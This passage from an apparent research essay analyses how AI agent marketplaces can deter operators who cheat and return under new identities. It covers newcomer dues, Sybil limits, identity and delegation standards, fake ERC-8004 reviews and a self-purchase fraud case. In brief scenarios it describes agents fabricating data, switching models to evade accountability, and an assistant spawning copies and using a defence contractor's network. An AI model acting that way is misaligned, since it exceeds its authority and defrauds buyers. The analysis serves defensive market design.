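The loss from treating newcomers worse than veterans is modest, but no market where new identities are free can avoid it. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population with turnover below 30% and occasional mistakes. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and returning under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to give veterans what newcomers lose. By the same logic, restricting newcomers to small jobs wastes more than making them sell at a discount,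 because nobody gains from the larger jobs they don't get.

Turnover matters more than anything else here. If a quarter of the players leave each round, honest players lose about 14% of what they could have earned, compared with 5% in the example above. Above about 38% turnover, dues stop working altogether because too many cheats would leave before being punished, even if veterans cheated every newcomer they met. Dues therefore wouldn't deter agents that operators create for a task or two and then delete.

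Dues for real newcomers take various forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay buyers whose cheques had to clear before the seller shipped anything, and traders of *Magic* playing cards who had to send their cards first if they had no reputation. They also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies. After a girl who said she was 15 had deceived its roughly 400 members for months, many stopped posting, and the group began to check that people really were such parents. The atmosphere of distrust put off some newcomers.

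### Entry fees and once-in-a-lifetime names

An explicit entry fee can replace the dues. It deters cheating in the same way, since a cheat who returns under a new identity must pay again, and buyers can then trust newcomers from the start. The market can share the proceeds among its participants, so the fee doesn't have to be wasted. But sharing the proceeds gives people a reason to stay just to collect their share, and anyone who plans a short visit never earns the fee back.

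Differences in wealth are a bigger problem. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market with poor participants and wealthy ones, to whom a dollar matters a hundredth as much. If a tenth of participants leave each round, a lifetime of honest trade is worth 10 to either group. The entry fee must be about 111 to stop wealthy participants from cheating, but the poor stay away once it exceeds 10. Agent markets have operators at both extremes, so a single flat fee would probably shut out hobbyists without deterring a well-funded fraudster.

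Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is for an intermediary to issue each person at most one special name for a given market, without publishing who holds it. People may still trade under ordinary names, but nobody cooperates with those who do. Choosing the special name therefore commits its holder to keeping it, which restores full cooperation without requiring dues or excluding the poor.

The intermediary can approve a new name without learning whose it is. With a technique called a blind signature, it checks the applicant's true identity and then signs the new name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Only the signed name appears in the market. The intermediary could still guess whose name it is by watching which new name appears just after an application, so a careful applicant waits a while before using the name.

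Under a scheme of once-in-a-lifetime names, someone can still get extra names by borrowing other people's identities. For AI agents, the certificate would have to go to the operator, because if every agent could get one, a hundred copies would have a hundred names.

### One operator or a hundred?

A permissionless market would rather manage without such an intermediary. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed why it can't, except under conditions that no large network meets. If no trusted party vouches for anyone, two identities can prove directly that they belong to two participants only by doing something that one participant could not do alone. For example, they might each solve a hard puzzle in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. Douceur proved four limits on tests of this kind:

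- A participant with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest member that the network wants to admit can pass as 1,000 members.
- Unless the network tests all identities at the same moment, a single computer can pass any number of tests one after another.
- If a newcomer can get in because, say, ten existing members vouch for it, ten cheats can let in as many invented members as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of them. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, that makes 100 false identities.

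Whitewashers get through because of the limit on timing. An operator who replaces one identity at a time never has to pass two tests at once, so a puzzle at registration barely slows them down.

Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can give each identity a large file to store and keep asking for pieces of it. An operator with many identities then needs space for all the files at the same time. A deposit that stays locked while an agent trades works similarly. In both cases, an operator with more resources can still run more identities.

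Douceur also warns that systems which seem to work without an authority often rely on a hidden one, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses, and can break if that authority makes an unrelated change. An open authority still has to make sure each participant gets only one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing this. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive in a large system.

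### Distrusting strangers in practice

Feldman and Chuang argue in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (2005) that a market that can't stop people from changing their names has to penalize newcomers. File-sharing networks were the main test case in the early 2000s because many of their users downloaded files without ever offering any.

Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated a file-sharing network in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. Initially, a third of the users always served others, a third never did, and a third decided based on how much the other user had given and taken. Serving a file lowered the server's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 7. Users gradually switched to whatever strategy seemed to earn more. Those who never served anyone changed identity after every transaction, so they always looked like strangers.

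Cooperation collapsed completely when users helped every stranger. Refusing every stranger worked when users could see everyone's past behaviour, but it failed when they knew only their own dealings, because honest users refused each other and never began cooperating. The best policy was to help strangers about as often as recent strangers had helped others. It worked with both kinds of record, and with shared records it did as well as refusing strangers until about 10% of the population was leaving after every transaction.

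The adaptive policy probably does no better than Friedman and Resnick's theorem allows, even though it treats honest newcomers generously once the whitewashers are gone. In the simulation's default settings, no user ever tries a strategy at random, so nobody reinvents whitewashing after it has died out. A real operator would notice that buyers trusted strangers again and go back to cheating. The policy also treats honest newcomers badly if they arrive during a burst of fraudulent ones.

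Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), calculated how much an identity must cost if players simply treat each partner as that partner treated them. It must cost more than the gain from cheating once, divided by the probability that there will be another round. This is the threshold *g/p* for a market without warnings and with certain detection, raised slightly because the game may end before the cheat has to buy a new name. When players rely on shared records instead, honest players can defeat whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even that may not be enough. The one-half depends on the details of the model. This distrust still does harm after the whitewashers are gone, because players continue to refuse honest strangers.

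The later paper *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2006) is more encouraging. It found that penalising all newcomers worked in many scenarios and significantly reduced performance only when turnover was high. Agent markets may well have high turnover, for the reason above.

All of these policies guard against strangers, but users with excellent records can also cheat. In another simulation, Feldman and colleagues let cooperative users keep their names when they turned to cheating. With records that never expired, cooperation thrived for 600 rounds. Then one well-regarded user began to exploit its reputation, others saw how much it gained and copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Giving more weight to recent behaviour prevented the collapse.

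### When a good record is worth cashing in

Gatta and colleagues analysed when an agent has a reason to turn like this. In their model, an agent's record consists of its reputation level, which describes how good its ratings are, and its maturity, which describes how much recent evidence supports them. Together these determine how much business clients entrust to the agent. An agent needs both to get any business, so one with a perfect score but no history gets none.

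In each period, the agent either stays honest or cheats. If it stays honest, it earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its future ratings. If it cheats, it immediately takes a much larger share of its clients' money, then pays a fixed cost to get back into business. In one version of the model, it keeps its identity and maturity, but one terrible rating is averaged into its score. In the other, it has to start again under a new identity, with both score and maturity close to zero.

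Gatta and colleagues first proved that a better or more mature record never makes an agent worse off. Reputation is a form of capital, and the risk of losing it gives the agent a reason to behave, but a better record also brings in more money that the agent could steal.

In the paper's baseline, the agent charges a 6% fee and could steal 70% of what clients entrust to it. Suppose it values next period's income at 90% of this period's. If it honestly handles a dollar every period, it earns six cents each time, and those fees are worth 60 cents today. Stealing the dollar brings in 70 cents, so only the cost of starting over can deter it from stealing. If a perfect record attracts $10,000 of business per period, that cost is about $446, after subtracting the little that the restarted agent will earn.

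An agent that handles $2,000 therefore stays honest, since stealing would bring in only $200 more than its future fees are worth. At $8,000 the difference is $800, and it steals. It starts stealing at about $4,460. Until then, its record keeps improving and buyers trust it more. These figures come from the model's simplest case, where reputations change so slowly that a restarted agent never recovers.

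In general, if θ (theta) is the share a cheat can take, *f* is the fee and β (beta) is the value of next period's income relative to this period's, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

*θ > f / (1 − β).*

The right-hand side is the value of an endless stream of fees on one dollar of business. If the agent values a dollar of next period's income at 95 cents instead of 90, that value rises from 60 cents to $1.20, and a better record makes the agent more reliable. The main risk then comes from agents with thin records, which have little to lose. So a market can make good reputations safer by letting honest agents charge higher fees, or by limiting how much of a client's money an agent can take at once.

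The condition predicts only whether temptation rises or falls, and it holds only when reputations change slowly. Gatta and colleagues checked it by solving the full model numerically. When each period changed the record by 0.1%, the formula's boundary between honesty and cheating nearly matched the numerical one. As they raised the rate towards 20%, the two boundaries diverged, and extra reputation increased temptation for some records and reduced it for others.

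With future prospects held equal, an agent has more reason to cheat the more of its record it keeps afterwards. A forced restart is therefore the harsher punishment, and in the numerical solutions, cheating was generally worthwhile for fewer kinds of record when a restart followed. An agent that keeps a long good record loses less because that record dilutes one bad rating. If each new rating has a weight of 10%, the worst possible rating only lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.81.

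However, the model fixes in advance what happens after a sanction, whereas a real operator would choose whichever outcome is better for it. Exclusion is therefore useful even where identities are free, because it stops the operator from continuing to trade on a slightly damaged record, though it can't keep the operator out. A warning leaves nearly the whole record in place, so it is a weak response to an agent that has just used an excellent reputation to take a large sum, even if this is technically a first offence.

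Under some further assumptions, the model also predicts that agents that never cheat put less effort into quality as their ratings rise, because an even better score would bring in little extra business. They put in more effort as their record matures, since a good score then attracts more business. An agent whose work gets worse after a run of perfect ratings may therefore be putting in less effort for this reason rather than preparing to steal.

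In this model, cheating always damages an agent's position, so no theft goes undetected, and each agent has only one identity at a time. Both assumptions make reputation look more effective than it would be in an open marketplace. Gatta and colleagues leave comparison with data from real agent markets to future work.

### What copying changes

People changed names online long before AI agents existed. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who told made-up stories about herself in an eating-disorder chat group. When the group found out and chased her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her too, she joined another. She got away with this repeatedly, though she had to write every message herself.

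An operator can run its copies in parallel. If each identity gets one free warning, an operator with 100 identities gets 100. If each offence brings in $200 and has a 50% chance of being discovered, the operator can take in about $40,000 by retiring each identity after its first warning. The profit per identity is the same as if it used them one after another, but the whole fraud may be over before the first complaint is heard.

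Parallel copies also make an excluded identity easier to replace, because an operator can build up honest records for spare identities in advance. The operator still has to pay dues for each spare, but when one identity is excluded, another with a good record can take over its customers the same day.

Every copy of a banned agent keeps its skill, whereas a banned human expert can't pass theirs on to a hundred assistants. Buyers who test newcomers for competence will therefore accept a banned agent that returns under a new identity, and may turn away an honest beginner whose agent is less polished.

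A person who returns under a new name still remembers the penalty and may be more careful. An agent that restarts with an empty memory doesn't remember it, and could sincerely say that it has never traded under another name. The penalty can then deter further misbehavior only through the operator, who does remember it.

Software that can fill in registration forms also removes the labour of creating identities. Friedman and Resnick mention slow registration procedures as a common kind of entry fee, wasteful but effective because they use up people's time. Gatta and colleagues note that operators can automate creating, running and coordinating many identities, which leaves charging money or checking the operator as the main obstacles.

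An identity can also stay in place while the agent behind it changes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that agents built on language models may replace their code or move between domains to evade responsibility, and that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities. Suppose the data seller has made ten thousand good sales, and its operator switches to a cheaper model that invents port calls. The seller's ratings are genuine, but they describe software that is no longer running. Conversely, an operator might respond to a second penalty by installing a model that doesn't fabricate anything, and the improved agent would start one offence away from a ban.

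## Who should bear the sanction: the running copy, the account, the model or the operator?

The data seller's operator now runs a thousand copies of the agent. All use the same model and instructions, and each serves its own clients. One copy delivers a file with two hundred invented port calls. The market could sanction that copy, the account it trades under, the configuration all the copies share, the language model, the operator, or the company that trained the model.

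It is unclear how many agents these copies amount to. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running one listed in the logs. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen grove whose trunks all share the same genes. Whether each trunk counts as an individual depends on why somebody is asking.

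The market wants to stop the fabrication, so it needs to find the cause, and the other 999 copies are evidence about it. Suppose each copy has delivered 20 files and buyers catch one fabrication in ten. If the shared instructions made every copy fabricate a fifth of its files, buyers would have caught about 330 of the thousand copies by now. A single case therefore suggests that something is wrong with that copy alone, perhaps because it read a web page with planted instructions. But the market can only reason this way if it knows that the thousand are copies of one agent. An operator who expects this reasoning can also have only one copy fabricate at a time and replace that copy whenever buyers catch it.

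### Stopping the copy or closing the account

Stopping the misbehaving copy ends the harm at once if the cause is in its memory. The only innocent people this affects are clients with unfinished jobs. But it doesn't deter the operator, who can start another copy for almost nothing. If the fault is in the shared instructions, the new copy will have it too.

The effect of closing an account depends on how the operator has divided its copies among accounts. If a thousand copies trade under one account, closing it for one copy's misconduct also stops the 999 that did nothing wrong, and their clients have to find another supplier. If each copy has its own account, the operator loses a thousandth of its business. Honest operators have good reason to collect all their ratings under one account, while an operator who expects sanctions will spread its copies over many. The same penalty therefore tends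 to hit honest operators harder.

### Banning a configuration or a model

An agent's configuration consists of its model version, instructions, tools and stored knowledge. Banning a faulty configuration would stop every copy that runs it, whichever account the copy uses. As with a product recall, the operator could return after fixing the fault. But an operator could evade the ban by changing one word of the instructions and calling the result a new configuration, and the ban might hit honest operators who built their agents from the same public template.

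*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes to identify agents by fingerprints of their algorithm and behaviour, as well as by cryptographic keys and a record of who is liable for them. The aim is to expose groups of agents that somebody has cloned or fitted with a different model. A fingerprint of the algorithm would reveal that the data seller had switched to a cheaper model while keeping its old ratings. The fingerprint would presumably also change with every honest update, so a market would still have to find out whether the new version was better or worse.

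A ban on the model makes sense if the model is at fault, for example if one version invents records whenever it runs out of real ones. But the ban would also stop every other operator that uses the model, including those who check its output. It would be hard to enforce too, because buyers can't see which model an agent runs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, point out that an attacker could copy another system's name into its requests. A public warning about the model would do less damage, since careful operators could add checks or switch models.

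### Punishing the operator or the developer

The operator decides what the instructions contain, how closely anyone checks the files, and whether to start another copy. A fine on the operator gives it a reason to make these decisions more carefully, no matter how many copies or accounts it has. But the fine also penalizes careful operators when a third party hijacks their agents. Excluding the operator would also cut off the clients of its other agents.

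Penalties on operators have to take the operator's size into account. If an automatic check wrongly flags 1% of genuine files, as in the earlier example, an honest operator whose thousand copies each deliver 20 files a year can expect 200 false accusations a year, or about four a week. A three-strikes rule would probably exclude it within the first week. The market should therefore judge operators by the share of their files that fail rather than the number. But large operators can then hide small frauds. If this operator fabricated 20 files and the check caught 16 of them, its flagged files would rise from about 200 to 216, hardly more than chance variation from year to year.

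The model's developer usually has more money than the operator and can't easily disappear. Making the developer pay would give it a reason to fix a model that invents records. But a marketplace normally has no contract with the developer and holds none of its money. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer knowing. Arbel and colleagues think that when an agent breaks the law, misuse or a mistake by some user is more likely to be the cause than an instruction from the developer. Honest customers would bear part of a developer's penalties through higher prices or tighter restrictions.

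### When the operator could not have prevented it

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification links each action of an AI system to a responsible human. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can hold the agents themselves accountable.

They think the law needs to be able to sanction both the responsible human and the AI agent. The human may be bankrupt, dead or in another country, and even a careful one can't predict or watch everything an agent does. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, nobody would want a legal system that could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. To deter an AI agent in the same way, a penalty has to fall on the agent that misbehaved rather than on a different agent.

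The comparison with Walmart probably understates what operators can do. An operator can rewrite its agent's instructions, replace its model and restrict its tools, whereas Walmart can't rewrite an employee's character. The argument for punishing agents directly also depends on whether they respond to penalties.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate unique to the company. The owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could give other agents limited permissions.

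If one of the data seller's thousand copies invented port calls, the fine would come out of the funds they all depend on, and nobody would need to decide how many agents there were. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to audit the agents under them carefully, because the managers need money and computing power to pursue whatever goals they have. They also expect badly run A-corps to go out of business.

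This selection may be too slow for a marketplace, where a fraud using many copies at once can be over before the first complaint. An owner could also let one A-corp fail after a fraud and then start another. The main protection against this is that founders would have to disclose who owns the company, so thick identification would still depend on thin identification. Later changes of ownership would also go on the public record, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

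### How an agent can prove who runs it

ERC-8004 gives the weakest proof. The operator's wallet signs the registration, which shows only that whoever controls the agent's entry holds that wallet's key. Other Ethereum standards may add more. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe ERC-8126, under which agents register themselves, go through several layers of verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. But only two of the 13 Ethereum standards they found that deal directly with AI agents are final. An ERC-8004 registration also doesn't show whether two agents have different operators, so whoever registers the most agents gets the most of whatever a market gives each agent, such as a vote or a free warning.

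Chan and colleagues would give each instance its own ID. They define an instance as roughly one chat session with one user, and even regenerating an answer creates a new instance. Each ID has one part for the AI system and one for the instance. It can also contain or link to other information, such as past incidents or the IDs of the instances that created this one. The company that hosts the system would create the ID and could sign it digitally so that nobody else could forge it.

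Chan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that creates sub-agents at several hosting companies to make scam calls. The police could follow the links from a sub-agent back to the original agent and its user. But a user can break the chain by pasting an old conversation into a new session, and an operator that runs a model on its own computers has no hosting company to sign for it. Other people's agents on the same system also share the first part of the ID, so the IDs wouldn't show that our thousand copies belong to one operator, though the hosting company could tell from its customer accounts.

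A signature alone also doesn't stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to other instances. Chan and colleagues call this "instance spoofing" and suggest binding an instance's ID to each of that instance's outputs.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and release it when someone has a good reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

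South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, worked out a technical design based on OpenID Connect, a widely used protocol for logging in to one service with an account from another. It uses three tokens, which are small pieces of data that a service can verify:

- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, which signs it after the user has logged in.
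- The agent's ID token describes the agent and can include its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token states what the agent may do on the user's behalf and for how long. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens so that nobody can attach it to a different agent.

The market would check these tokens before letting the agent trade. It could impose a role ban by refusing any delegation from this user that includes selling. How well the ban works depends on how thoroughly the identity provider checks its users. South and colleagues allow the link to be as simple as an email account, and a banned operator can open a new one in minutes.

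Subcontracting makes it harder to decide who should bear the sanction. The data seller might hire a second agent to collect port calls in the Black Sea, and that agent might hire a third that fabricates them. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, found none ready for practical use that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the original human. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to check the entire chain and would stop agents from passing on more permissions than they have. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, although companies already combine agents from several providers. The simplest answer for a marketplace is to hold the seller responsible for its subcontractors, as builders usually are for theirs.

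With a personhood credential, an issuer certifies that the holder is a real person who has not received one from it before. *Personhood credentials* (2024) suggests that a state could offer one to everyone with a tax number, without being able to trace how people use it. Holders could then vouch for AI agents without giving their names.

| Proposal | Who signs what | What someone can revoke | Can a market link two agents of one operator? |
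|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 registration | The operator's wallet signs the entry | No issuer exists to revoke it; markets can ignore the entry | Only through clues such as a shared wallet |
| Instance IDs | The hosting company signs the ID | Services can block the ID; the host can shut down the instance | Only if the ID includes the user |
| Identity binding | The design leaves this open | Certificates about the agent, on terms still to be settled | Through whoever holds the legal identity |
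| Delegation tokens | The identity provider signs the user's token; the user signs the delegation | The delegation, which can also expire | Yes, if the operator uses the same login |
| Personhood credentials | The issuer certifies the person | A market can suspend the holder | Yes, if the market requires it, but not across markets |

### Know your agent

Payment companies have begun to use such checks, often calling them "know your agent" after banks' "know your customer" checks. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends three checks before a business acts on an agent's request. The business should verify the operator's signature, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the person confirm again.

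*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and that Visa and Stripe introduced similar services around the same time. With Agent Pay, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. The cardholder's bank has presumably checked its customer's identity, so an abusive buyer can't erase its record just by renaming its agent.

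This helps less with our data seller, because these schemes identify agents that buy things. Agents that pay with stablecoins from their own wallets may not have a bank account behind them. Loosemore also expects many agents to show no credentials, since some work inside the customer's own browser or app and look exactly like the customer. He therefore recommends limits on actions, whoever takes them.

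### The case for verified principals

In their Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues argue that, to prevent whitewashing and Sybil attacks, open markets should tie every agent to a verified human principal, the person it acts for. A reputation system can then detect when many good ratings come from one source and ignore them.

Their evidence that this matters comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 humans behind them, or one for every 88 agents. This is stronger evidence that identities are easy to create than it is of fraud, because a person can have good reasons to run dozens of agents. But it does show that the number of agents endorsing something is almost useless as a measure of independent support.

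Reid and colleagues acknowledge that although the cryptographic standards exist, no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents, and companies have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. They point to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that made secure connections nearly universal on the web, as the closest model. This comparison seems optimistic, because Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can check in seconds. To confirm that an applicant is a real person with no other credential, somebody has to look at documents or rely on an organisation that has.

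Revoking a credential is also difficult. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it, there is no reliable way to tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly and must be renewed. If a credential lasts a week, a banned seller could keep trading for up to a week with anyone who hasn't learned of the ban. Shorter periods would reduce this delay, but honest agents that run for months would have to renew more often.

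### Recognising a banned operator without knowing its name

A market can keep out a banned operator without knowing who the operator is, as long as it can tell whether it has banned that operator before. Personhood credentials come close to revealing only whether there was an earlier ban.

The holder's software sends the market a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that the holder has a valid credential without showing the credential or revealing anything else about it. The software also sends a pseudonym specific to this market. It can create the pseudonym by feeding the market's name and a secret number from the credential into a mathematical function that nobody can run backwards. The same credential then always produces the same pseudonym in this market and an unrelated one in every other market.

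Suppose the market bans the data seller after its third offence and puts the operator's pseudonym on a list. The operator can open a new wallet and restart the software under a new name, but the operator's credential still produces the old pseudonym, so the market turns it away. This works without the market learning the operator's name or the issuer learning about the ban. The market could also count warnings against each pseudonym. The effect resembles that of once-in-a-lifetime names.

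Several design choices weaken the ban. A person can get one credential from each issuer, so a market that accepts five issuers gives a cheat up to five chances. *Personhood credentials* also lets services allow each person several verified accounts, perhaps three, that nobody can link to one another. This is good for privacy, but it means that banning one account leaves the other two active. Because the pseudonyms differ between markets, an operator banned from one market can start again in another.

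The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues describe could solve the last problem. It would know each operator's legal identity but could tell markets only whether any of them had excluded that operator. It could also cover companies, and it could disclose the name if a defrauded buyer wanted to sue, since a victim can't sue someone known only by a pseudonym. But everyone would have to trust the intermediary with a list of names that thieves could steal and governments could demand.

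### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeepers

Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. In a marketplace, it can also reveal business secrets. If rivals could see which agents work for our grain trader and which port records those agents buy, they could tell which exports the trader was investigating. Even without names, a permanent ID lets others follow an agent from one purchase to the next, much as cookies track people across websites. Using a different pseudonym in each market limits this tracking to a single market, though the market's owner can still track the agent there.

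Any identity requirement also excludes people who can't meet it. *Personhood credentials* cites estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. People who run agents on their own computers may have to use a hosting company to get an ID.

A common reply is to make credentials voluntary, or to require them only where a lot is at stake. Chan and colleagues recommend asking for IDs for activities such as large financial transactions, while still letting agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a limited rate. The data seller, for example, could sell five-cent queries anonymously but show a credential before taking forty-dollar orders.

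Voluntary credentials may soon become mandatory in practice, though. *Personhood credentials* predicts that trustworthy operators will want to show theirs, so buyers will start to suspect anyone who doesn't. The paper presents this as an advantage because it makes the system useful without compulsion, but an honest operator without a credential would still lose customers.

Whoever issues the credentials gains power over who can trade. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents, and a private issuer may answer to nobody. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues recount the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that the websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Having several issuers lets people who are refused by one apply to another, but it also gives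 banned operators more chances to return.

### Front companies and borrowed credentials

Binding agents to verified people makes whitewashing harder, but a banned operator can still trade under someone else's name by founding a subsidiary with a different director, or by buying or stealing a credential. *Personhood credentials* reports an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year as of 2022. It also warns of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them to bots.

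Credential theft is the worst case for innocent people. If someone commits fraud with a stolen credential, the market bans the rightful owner, who may not have another credential. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence of who did something. Requiring holders to prove regularly that they still control their credentials makes stolen and borrowed ones less useful, but adds work for honest operators.

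Lending a credential should be less attractive, because the lender risks a ban. That risk deters anyone who wants to use the market, but most people have no plans to sell shipping records and would lose nothing if banned. They might lend their credential for just enough money to cover the trouble. If that price were $200, the data seller's operator would still profit from cheating, because with one free warning a new identity has to cost at least $600 to deter it. The market would have to add the missing $400, for example by making newly verified operators earn their customers' trust slowly or pay a deposit.

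## Can reputation and probation make a good record hard to replace?

A slow start for newcomers can add the missing $400 to the cost of replacing an identity. Suppose an established seller of port records earns $200 a month, while a new one earns nothing in its first month and $100 in each of the next two. An operator that switches to a new identity then loses $400 in earnings. Graduated sanctions therefore deter more when a clean new record is worth much less than an old good one. But if the operator can skip those three months by fabricating good reviews for a dollar, replacing its identity costs only $201, a dollar more than the borrowed credential.

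### What a good record costs on ERC-8004

Zhang and colleagues cite figures on fake reviews from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers every registration and feedback record in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
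| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback except from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of the identities don't point to a description file. On BSC, most agents have a valid file, but very few list a service. Placeholders aren't necessarily suspicious, because some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

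The registry accepts almost any number as feedback, under any label, so it holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, response times and revenues in dollars. Its built-in summary is a plain average, so a reviewer can move it as far as they like with a single extreme entry. The only rule against self-praise bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but they can get around this by using a second wallet. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent the kind of payment x402 normally uses, so most had probably never bought anything from an agent.

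Besides sharing a source of funds, the largest groups of flagged reviewers gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. Some of this feedback probably comes from software filling the registry in bulk rather than from sellers promoting themselves, but it is useless to buyers either way.

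On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 through x402, 259 times the cost of a fabricated record. Xiong and colleagues take this ratio as a sign that manipulation is profitable, but $0.70 gives little reason to cheat. The ratio matters mainly as a warning about what could happen once such records attract larger sums.

They recommend six changes to the standard:

- Hide identities that fail a common test of whether an agent is really there.
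- Give each feedback label a fixed unit and range.
- Use a median or a trimmed average, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each record to refer to a real payment or task.
- Make feedback more expensive as its influence grows, for example through a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- Treat wallets with a common funder or a common verified identity as one reviewer.

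The last two matter most for graduated sanctions because they make a false record harder to create. Requiring a payment helps less than it seems to, because an operator can pay itself.

### A seller with thirty customers of its own

Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents buy services from one another, has published an account of an operator that did this. In March 2026, two days after the marketplace opened, a new seller listed 15 services at one cent per call. Thirty buyer accounts then appeared, some within seconds of each other, and bought only from this seller. They made 6,039 calls in under four hours, which was 96% of all calls on record when the marketplace's staff investigated.

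The seller needed 100 successful calls to reach the marketplace's "Audited" tier. The marketplace kept 5% of each payment and the rest went back to the same operator, so those 100 calls cost the operator five cents. The whole campaign cost about $3 in fees.

Agoragentic banned the seller, suspended the thirty buyers, emptied all their wallets and took the seller's $5 bond. It already had software that would have recognised the cluster of new accounts, but nobody had connected it to the live system. The software now runs every five minutes.

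The marketplace also changed its tiers to count only successful calls. This would not have stopped the seller, because self-purchases also succeed, and Agoragentic acknowledges that the next step would be to require several different outside buyers. Agoragentic's account is the only one of the case, and it reports no losses by other users. But the operator lost only $5, a reputation worth five cents, and whatever was in the wallets, which shows how little reaching the top tier can mean.

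### A hundred identities behind one link

Both markets counted reviews or purchases equally, no matter who they came from. A buyer can instead count only the trust that starts from itself. Suppose agents state in dollars how much they would risk on one another:

- The trader's agent trusts a weather service with $100 and a seller of satellite images with $50.
- The image seller trusts the weather service with $30.
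- The weather service once bought a genuine file from the data seller and trusts it with $40.
- The data seller's operator runs a hundred other identities, which all trust one another with $1,000. The data seller trusts each of them with $1,000 too.

The maximum flow is the largest amount that can pass from one point in such a network to another without exceeding the limit of any link. The trader's agent can send $40 through the weather service to the data seller, and from there to any of the hundred identities. It could also start with the image seller, but that route leads through the weather service to the same $40 link, which is already full. The maximum flow is therefore $40, whether the operator directs all of it to one identity or 40 cents to each of the hundred.

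The maximum flow equals the capacity of the narrowest "cut", the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the two sides. Here the cut is the single $40 link, so to get more than $40, the operator must persuade another real agent to trust it. A market that instead let buyers risk $40 on every well-reviewed identity would expose them to a loss of $4,000.

Zhang and colleagues built AgentValve on this principle. A payment goes through three steps:

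1. The buyer's software looks for one or more routes to the seller that have enough free capacity.
2. A smart contract checks the routes, pays the seller, and reserves the amount on every link so that no other payment can use it.
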